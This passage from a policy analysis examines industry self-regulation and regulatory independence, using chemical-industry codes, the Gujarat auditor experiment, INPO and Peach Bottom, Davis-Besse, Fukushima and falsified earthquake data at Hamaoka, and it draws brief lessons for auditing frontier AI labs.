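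Members had been able to ask for an outside review since 1994, and about half had done so by July 2000. A team that included managers from other chemical companies checked that the company had, say, a plan for transport accidents, but did not check whether the plan worked. The reviewed company owned the report and decided who could see it.

The new system began in 2005 and was compulsory. Independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years, according to an early draft of a study of the change (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

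The finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

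These results suggest that outside checks were not enough. The second study could have missed a modest improvement because serious accidents are rare, but the first was less likely to, because it could measure emissions every year. One likely explanation is that the auditors were still certifying management systems, so a company could pass by showing that it had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, whatever the goals were. Members also had less to add by complying with the programme, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

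King is more optimistic about the reforms. He cites a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Terlaak, which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. But that article appeared the year compulsory certification began, so the later studies are better evidence of certification's effects.

### Which programmes attract and keep good performers

Other American trade associations also wrote codes, and Nash compares how they checked on their members. Four of the codes worked as follows in about 2000.

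| Members of the association | Did they have to adopt the code? | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers (Responsible Care) | Yes | Optional |
| Chemical distributors | Yes | Compulsory |
| Forestry and paper companies | Yes | Optional |
| Textile makers | No | None |

Lenox, who co-wrote a 2003 study of Responsible Care with Nash, thinks adverse selection and moral hazard are likely in any programme without explicit penalties. By that reasoning, the distributors' code should have had the least trouble with these problems, because their association expelled companies that refused outside checks. In 1995 it expelled three for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It later expelled nine more for refusing to allow auditors on site, though it kept the names secret.

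The distributors were stricter mainly because of their suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check the firms that carried and sold their products, and distributors grew tired of a different inspection from each manufacturer. A single demanding audit was less trouble. Manufacturers could also stop doing business with a distributor that failed it, a penalty no association could impose alone. A group of 18 manufacturers went further and paid for inspections of how distributors worked, including how they unloaded trucks, rather than whether they had written procedures.

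Chemical makers seem to have been more willing to police their distributors than themselves. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members of Responsible Care, some of which admitted that the programme had changed little inside their plants. Yet all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals, a real change in conduct that the emissions data would not show. Nobody had yet measured whether the distributors became safer as a result.

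The firms that most need to improve may be the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kept their commitments to police themselves. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

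Inspections help while threats do not, possibly because firms that volunteer under threat only want the threat to go away and are less likely to mean it than firms that volunteer freely. This complicates the argument that the prospect of a law will make firms regulate themselves. Firms that expect a law may well make promises, but somebody still has to check whether they keep them. The finding may not carry over completely, though, because a threat to punish one plant differs from a threat to pass a law.

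### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Audits might do more if auditors measured results and had good reason to report them honestly. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

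Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The other half had a new one with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
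- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings had been.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often only just. The new system cut these false readings by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false readings, since a change of personnel cannot explain the difference.

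The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment supports LawAI's objection to letting AI developers hire their own verifiers, and it suggests a fairly cheap remedy. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might not have been enough. They have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped separately, but it comes from outside the randomised comparison.

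The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. A trade association that copied the audits would get more honest reports but would not have those powers. The auditors were measuring pollution, and a pollution reading is easier to check than a judgement about whether a company manages its risks well, because an engineer can repeat the reading a fortnight later.

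### What would settle the question

Nobody assigned companies to Responsible Care at random, so studies of it lack the advantage that the Gujarat experiment had. This matters in the accident study, where the same data suggest anything from about 42 per cent more accidents at members' plants to 69 per cent fewer, depending on the method. More data of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement between methods.

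An association could gather better evidence with little extra effort when it introduces a new requirement. The chemical makers had about three years to bring in certification, and they could have drawn lots to decide which plants went first. Comparing the early and late plants would have shown what certification did, at least in the short run. To test the effect of membership itself, an association could offer a randomly chosen group of non-members free help with joining and compare them with those that received no offer.

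The researchers would also need measurements that do not come from the companies. The Responsible Care studies use emissions figures reported by the plants themselves, so a programme that taught its members to keep better records could appear to increase their emissions. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to misreport, which is one reason to give the accident study some weight despite its imprecise estimates.

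Even a good trial could miss a programme's effects on firms that don't join. If Responsible Care did push non-members to clean up, comparing them with members would make the programme look useless even though it worked. Researchers could deal with this by comparing whole industries or regions, but they would need many of them.

In industries with few firms, such as nuclear power, nearly all of them tend to join at about the same time, which leaves almost no outsiders for comparison. Frontier AI also has too few labs for a trial of whether membership improves safety. But a body that audits labs' safety commitments could still assign its auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests, which would soon show whether the first team's reports were honest.

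## Can companies discipline one another? The US nuclear operators

American nuclear operators built a stronger programme than the chemical makers did. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, sends engineers from other companies to watch how each plant runs. In 1988 it helped to force out the leaders of one of its member companies.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

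In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to find out why. The operators' training had met the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. But the commission called those rules "shallow" and "inadequate for responding to the accident", as Time's *Energy* reported that year.

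A company could therefore obey every rule and still be unprepared for an accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a network for sharing news of faults and errors. The commission wanted this self-policing in addition to strict government standards.

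INPO began work in December 1979, two months after the report. But the report already mentions a "recently created" INPO that might run the programme, so the utilities had evidently started setting it up before anyone told them to.

Fear of a second accident explains much of their haste, as Rees argued. The companies also had unusually little to lose by helping one another. Most held local monopolies and sold power at prices that state regulators set, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers when one in Georgia learned to run its reactors better. But the Kemeny Commission warned that a utility might put off a safety measure if the state would not let it recover the cost from customers, and it asked state regulators to bear that in mind.

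Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). No established operator free-rides by staying out, so the remaining problem is members that do not comply.

### Inspection and grading

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO closely to learn whether the oil industry should have something similar. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes the INPO system at the time.

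INPO evaluated each of 66 sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one visit and could not work for the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up its findings and discussing them with INPO's president. Inspectors watched operators respond to simulated events and looked at how managers dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

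The plant then had to write down what it would do about each problem. INPO followed up, most closely at the weakest plants, and arranged for other companies to lend staff.

INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 operating companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

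This seems to have held executives' attention. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately", he said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO can judge plants partly because its salaries match the industry's. Members fund it according to how many reactors they own, and its budget for 2010 was $99 million. Its executive vice-president, Jeff Place, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that it now has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan. INPO has also added continuous monitoring. All stations now report the same data, and INPO sorts them into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent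 are in the category that needs the least, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030.

INPO's accreditation of training programmes has more legal force than the rest of its work, because the NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its rule on training. The accrediting board draws its 16 to 24 members from the industry, universities, training outside the nuclear field and people the NRC nominates. Five members decide each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years, and the NRC reviews the process annually. This part of INPO's work is close to supervised self-regulation, and it deals with the weakness in training that the Kemeny Commission found.

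Finally, INPO collects incident reports. Its analysts ask plant employees for candid accounts of what went wrong, work out the causes and send the lessons to all members. When INPO posts lessons from an inspection, it leaves out the plant's name.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became the best-known test of this system. Most of the detail comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC later that month.

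Over three years INPO took its complaints to more and more people who could act on them.

| Date | INPO's step | Who heard from INPO |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Evaluation finds declining performance and weak accountability | Chief executive and chief operating officer |
| January 1986 | Grade of 5, then a special letter about managers' defensiveness | The same two executives |
| April 1986 | Follow-up visit and a private meeting | The same two executives |
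| April 1987 | Panel of five industry advisers, formed at the chief executive's request | Senior management |
| August 1987 | Briefing, at the board committee's request | Committee of the board |
| January 1988 | Letter calling for major changes at head office | The whole board and, at INPO's request, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

The private meeting in April 1986 followed an incident in March, when operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reaction. Similar errors at other plants had already been reported, and Pate complained that Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them.

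The NRC was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, and NRC staff described a "generally complacent attitude" in the control room. That autumn INPO found some improvement and raised the plant's grade to 4.

Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the order came after the agency's investigators confirmed reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. The engineers had told managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing improved.

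Witnesses later described worse behavior in the company's own interviews. One said everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

*Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more credit, stating that its concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. Pate's letter does not support this. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak supervision more than two years earlier, but its warnings had not stopped the plant from running, and Pate mentions no sleeping operators in the chronology until the shutdown. The chapter also states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that was already the rule in 1986, nobody applied it to Peach Bottom, which ran for more than a year after its first 5.

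INPO had much more effect after the plant closed. The company wanted to blame the operators, but the advisory panel told senior managers that head office was responsible. Pate told the board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but its improvements would probably not last. In September INPO returned the plant's rating to 5. When its inspectors presented their findings at head office in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganised the company. In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews about sleeping operators until Pate insisted.

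In a January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that the company had removed or disciplined operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at head office. Austin resigned on 3 February. Citing Rees's history, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, credits INPO with orchestrating the dismissal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

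The NRC then imposed a civil penalty, the largest ever for a utility according to NRC (1988) correspondence. NRC chairman Zech promised that the plant would not restart until the agency was satisfied that the public was safe.

The case therefore shows less about the power of peer pressure than the legend suggests. For 27 months, private criticism from peers failed to move the two executives who most needed to hear it. It worked when it reached the board, while the plant was shut down by government order. Without the NRC behind it, an industry body might have kept writing letters with no effect.

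### The regulator, the insurer and the cost of a neighbour's accident

The NRC's power to close plants supports INPO even when the agency takes no action. INPO meets NRC officials four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies them when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. A chief executive who ignores INPO's criticism therefore risks the NRC soon hearing about the problem.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, also applies pressure. It covers damage to the plant itself, decontamination and losses from interrupted power. Trout writes that NEIL's members must join INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a slightly looser rule, under which a company that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would achieve equivalent oversight. According to the paper, no company had tried this, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed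 cancelling the cover of one that did. NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office and charged lower premiums to plants with good ones. It had gone further at Peach Bottom, where it required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report from late 1984.

This gives INPO a sanction that trade associations usually lack. An operator that left INPO could lose the insurance on a plant worth billions of dollars.

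Insurers also inspect reactors themselves. Trout explains that accidents are too rare for an insurer to set prices from past claims, so it has to model the causes of accidents and send engineers to look at plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, has no competitor for that business, so it can share safety advice with its customers without worrying that a rival will copy the advice and undercut it.

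The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, makes operators pay for one another's accidents. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, every operator has to pay a "retrospective premium" of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, according to the NRC. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these premiums would raise about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total, including the private insurance, at $15.5 billion. The NRC says a court could add a 5 per cent surcharge to the premiums, and Congress would have to consider further relief if the money ran out.

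Suppose an accident causes $15.5 billion of harm to the public. If the company responsible owned a single reactor, it would owe $158 million, about 1 per cent of the harm. It would also have a wrecked plant, but other operators would pay nearly all of the compensation. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would owe $1.58 billion, however well it ran them. The Act therefore does little to make careless operators take more care, but it gives careful ones a strong reason to watch them.

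The premiums alone probably do not explain why operators pay for INPO. Its 2010 budget came to about $950,000 per reactor. At today's maximum premium, that spending would pay for itself only if INPO lowered the yearly chance of an accident on this scale, anywhere in the fleet, by about 0.6 percentage points. INPO would have to prevent about one such accident every 170 years, which is a lot to expect when American plants have never had one. Operators must have cared more about the danger that one accident could close every plant, and about the money that a well-run plant earns.

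Trout thinks AI developers should face a similar regime, with compulsory insurance and strict but capped liability for catastrophic accidents. He does not expect insurance to replace regulation.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became much more reliable after the 1979 accident. They ran about 60 per cent of the time a year later, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, Claims Journal reported. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. *Changing Business as Usual* also reports that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s.

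It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, since there are no non-members to compare its members with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants might have improved under those rules alone.

The timing suggests that market pressure mattered too. In 1992, when INPO was 12 years old, reactors were producing only about 71 per cent of their maximum output. Most of the improvement came over the next 15 years, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition and a plant's owner could keep more of the profit from running it well. But INPO may have needed years to build up its expertise and authority, so the delay is only weak evidence that INPO was ineffective.

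Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That research is a master's thesis, Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, which used a computer simulation to model how information moves through the industry and connected this to an existing model of a utility. The simulation can show how a utility would improve if INPO taught it in the way the model assumes, but not that real plants improved for that reason. Money was also changing plants' behaviour, and Turek (1995), *System Dynamics Analysis of Financial Factors in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, written under the same supervisor, had already studied the financial side of running a plant.

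Much of what INPO asks of a plant would probably be worth doing for profit. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Preventing one shutdown per reactor every ten years would roughly cover the $950,000 a year that INPO cost in 2010. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents for the same reason.

A harder test would be whether INPO insists on expensive precautions that never increase output, such as protection against a flood that may come once in ten thousand years. The figures on output and shutdowns don't measure this.

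People who know both systems think highly of INPO's inspections. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that they were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has a reason to praise them, since he cites the industry's safety culture to justify cutting his own agency's inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and questions whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO's inspections failed to prevent the severe corrosion that workers discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

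On balance, INPO has probably made reactors safer, mainly because it inspects how people work and its inspectors know the job, but nobody has measured how much safer.

### Candour inside, no public check

INPO shows its grades to executives and insurers but not to people who live near the plants. In January 1986, only a small group could have known that Peach Bottom had the lowest grade in the system.

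INPO's incident reports are confidential too, and the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project spent eight years trying to make them public. According to the D.C. Circuit's 1991 opinion in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, INPO had shared the reports with the NRC under an agreement since 1982. In 1984 the group asked the NRC for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to most government records. The NRC refused because the Act exempts confidential commercial information.

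Under the test courts then used, such information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get information in future or would harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had the power to demand the reports, so it could not easily claim it would lose access to them. Its better argument was that the reports would become less useful, because plant employees would speak less frankly to INPO's analysts if their words might become public.

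In 1991 three judges sent the case back for evidence on this point, asking for testimony from ordinary plant employees. The full court then took over the case and decided it without that testimony. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled by seven votes to four that the government may keep information secret if a company supplied it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. This test was easier to meet than the previous one. The majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that companies would stop cooperating if the government broke their confidence. The Department of Justice reported in 1993 that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

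The group also alleged that the NRC had planned to make plants report far more incidents, but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. If so, the voluntary system replaced a planned legal duty and kept the information out of public view. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way gives the public the most information.

Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. She argued that the reports, together with what the NRC did about them, would show the public how well the agency was doing its job. Under the new test, she wrote, a company could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

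The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is plausible for incident reports, which depend on what operators are willing to admit. It is weaker for grades, because INPO could publish a plant's grade without revealing what any employee had said. Publication might put INPO under pressure to grade leniently, since its board consists largely of utility executives and a bad public grade could hurt a company's share price. But under the present system the public has to trust that someone acts on a bad grade, and at Peach Bottom nobody did so effectively until the NRC shut the plant.

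### The startups of 2026

INPO developed among utilities that all ran large reactors and had all lived through Three Mile Island. Many of the companies now entering the industry have never built a reactor. Camacho reported that, in April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's supplier programme. The pilot aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July.

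One more company, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open, two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply. These companies are designing reactors and do not yet run commercial plants, so their absence is less alarming than an operator's would be, but many new developers want to own and run their plants themselves.

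Aalo said it was too early to commit. It did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, and it thought INPO's model would need careful adaptation to fit them. In the meantime it would use INPO's best practices on its own. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the startups are trying to make money and question anything that does not directly help them do so, and that they have not seen for themselves how INPO makes plants more reliable. Place acknowledged to Gallier that developers also have designs to protect, and INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that they can talk.

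Some of the pressures that keep the established operators cooperating are also weaker for these companies. The retrospective premiums apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so the owner of a smaller reactor would not have to help pay for another company's accident. The NRC's training rule, which leads companies to seek INPO accreditation, covers new reactors that seek a licence under the agency's two traditional procedures, while the pilot relies on authorisation from the Department of Energy. A startup has no fleet of profitable reactors to lose if the public turns against nuclear power.

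Place answers that an accident at any plant, including a newcomer's, would endanger the whole industry. He told Camacho that working together also lowers costs, and that INPO has experience with newer designs, having helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. INPO has invited the newcomers onto an advisory committee where they can help shape what it offers them. Its supplier programme already had 11 members, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five.

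INPO cannot make any US nuclear operator join. Insurers may have more success, because they consider INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

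## Can a nuclear regulator stay independent of its industry?

INPO's warnings changed little at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. INPO therefore needs a regulator that will act against the industry, but an industry can capture a regulator too. Nuclear power is a good test of regulatory independence because the United States and Japan both began with one arm of government promoting and regulating reactors, and both later separated the two jobs.

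### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 it also asked the commission to encourage private companies to build power reactors and to protect the public from those reactors. A strict safety rule could delay a plant that the commission was supposed to encourage. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Department of Energy now promotes nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles safety. The Washington Times (2011) contrasted this division with the close ties between regulators and utilities in Japan.

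The biggest change was that NRC officials no longer had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so holding up a reactor no longer conflicted with part of their job. The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and under the Act the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The boards that hold public hearings on reactor licences also moved to the NRC, so objectors no longer had to make their case to an agency responsible for promoting nuclear power.

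Other ties to the industry survived. Many of the NRC's first employees came from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Kemeny Commission found in 1979 that some of that agency's philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. Licensed companies pay most of the NRC's budget through fees. People also move between the NRC and the industry. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, has spent decades at the NRC and has also worked for a nuclear utility and at INPO.

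The fees are probably less of a problem than they seem, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and a company cannot withhold its fee to punish a strict inspector. A more serious problem is that the NRC depends on operators for information, as it learned at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked reactor owners to check for cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked most of the way round could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The NRC wanted the highest-risk plants to inspect by 31 December, though owners could argue for a later date. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002.

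NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the official in charge of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February if it took extra precautions.

The inspection found cracked nozzles. It then led workers to an unexpected cavity where leaking boric acid had eaten through about 6¾ inches of steel, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

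The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the later date was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. The official who forwarded the draft order said he had never meant to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. The inspector general found no sign that the staff who had approved the order shared this doubt.

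In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the commissioners' chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that they unanimously rejected every finding except part of one, which criticised the staff for not documenting their reasons or fully understanding the plant's precautions. The NRC's experts had all agreed that running the plant until 16 February posed no significant safety concern, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The experts had not known about the corrosion, and Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them as if they had.

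Meserve has the stronger argument about the nozzles, but the experts had relied partly on what FirstEnergy told them. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

This was probably not capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, because it involved a single decision and the company got its way partly by deceiving the regulator. But one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies, which gave the staff a respectable reason to look for a compromise.

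The NRC had also missed earlier signs. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, its resident inspector saw a picture, which GAO reproduces, of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. GAO found that inspectors did not recognise the importance of such signs, and that the NRC inspected FirstEnergy less and asked it fewer questions because it considered the company a good performer. Afterwards the NRC trained its inspectors to spot corrosion and leaks, and changed its safety culture reviews to detect sooner when a company stopped putting safety first.

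INPO was evaluating Davis-Besse in those years too, but its evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its teams noticed the acid.

### Japan before Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The plant's safety regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power.

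Senior Japanese officials often retired into jobs at the companies they had overseen, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry counted 68 of its former elite officials who had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, five of them at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi. Thirteen still held senior posts in 2011, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). The prospect of such a job gave officials a motive to be lenient, but these counts don't establish that it affected any decision.

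An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, and described the regulators as captured.

The inquiry also found that in the early 1990s a government safety panel considered whether plants should have to withstand a long loss of all electrical power. The panel asked the power companies to help write the reasons for not requiring this, then decided against the requirement. In 2006 the regulator told companies to recheck old plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO planned to delay its final report until 2016, and the regulator did not force it to move faster. The regulator and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out its power.

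The inquiry found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it fought them and dragged out talks through the power companies' association. Fukushima is a much stronger case of capture than Davis-Besse because the regulator gave way repeatedly, the companies meant it to, and the rules they resisted covered the kind of failure that destroyed the plant. It is easier to see which rules mattered after an accident, but the power companies should not have helped write the government's reasons in any case.

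### The safeguards in Japan's new agency

Japan closed the old regulator in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The law that set it up, published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), places it under the Environment Ministry and has several safeguards against capture:

- The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint any of the five commissioners.
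- Dismissing a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct also takes the consent of both houses.
- Nobody who works for a nuclear company can be a commissioner.
- The NRA must have public rules on disclosing nuclear companies' donations to commissioners' research.
- It must disclose the information it holds, to guarantee "the public's right to know".

The rule on dismissal is stronger than the American one, which gave the Senate no say.

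An early worry was that politicians would gain more control over the NRA. The law called for a review after three years, with the option of moving the agency to the Cabinet Office. *Foreign advisers fear for loss of nuclear regulator's independence* (The Japan Times, 2015) reported that the NRA's foreign advisers feared it would lose its independence if moved. The law as amended in 2022 still keeps the agency under the Environment Ministry.

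The safeguards have worked less well against METI. The ban on industry employees does not cover former METI officials, who came to hold the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat. When the government wanted reactors to run longer, secretariat staff met METI without keeping records, because they considered talks with other ministries exempt from the record-keeping rules. RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* complains that the NRA then ordered staff to record such meetings but not telephone calls.

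The 60-year limit on a reactor's life later moved from the NRA's law to one that METI administers. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, certain shutdown periods no longer count towards the limit, so plants can run past 60 years, but the NRA must check an ageing plant after 30 years and every ten years after that. One of the NRA's five commissioners, a geologist, voted against the plan. The public has less reason to trust a decision that officials prepared in unrecorded meetings with the ministry that wanted it, though treating a plant's maximum age as energy policy is reasonable if the regulator can still close an unsafe plant before it reaches that age.

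The NRA also borrows staff from companies it regulates, including for its licensing departments. It does not let them handle their own employer's business. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a protest against the practice by the campaign group CNIC, concedes that they are not a large share of the agency's 1,064 employees.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

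The NRA's worst failure so far has more to do with data than with staffing. To restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which stands where seismologists expect a huge earthquake, Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. It told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees had picked the set they wanted, then chosen the other 19 to make it look average.

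Suppose honest simulations give peaks between 800 and 1,600 units, with an average of 1,200. A company that wants an average of 1,000 can keep running simulations until it has 20 that cluster around 1,000, and discard the rest. A regulator who sees only those 20 will find no error in the arithmetic.

Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments at Chubu, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. Chubu's president and chairperson resigned in September 2026, as ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported, and the company withdrew its restart application.

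The NRA had accepted Chubu's estimate as reasonable in September 2023, according to Xinhua's *日本监管部门将滨冈核电站数据造假定为最严重级别* (2026). Its long review at least kept the reactors from restarting on false data. But a legally independent regulator can still approve a false number if only people working for the company ran the simulations. The Gujarat experiment, in which independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, suggests a remedy. The NRA could rerun a sample of each company's simulations, or require the company to register its method before seeing any results.

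### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

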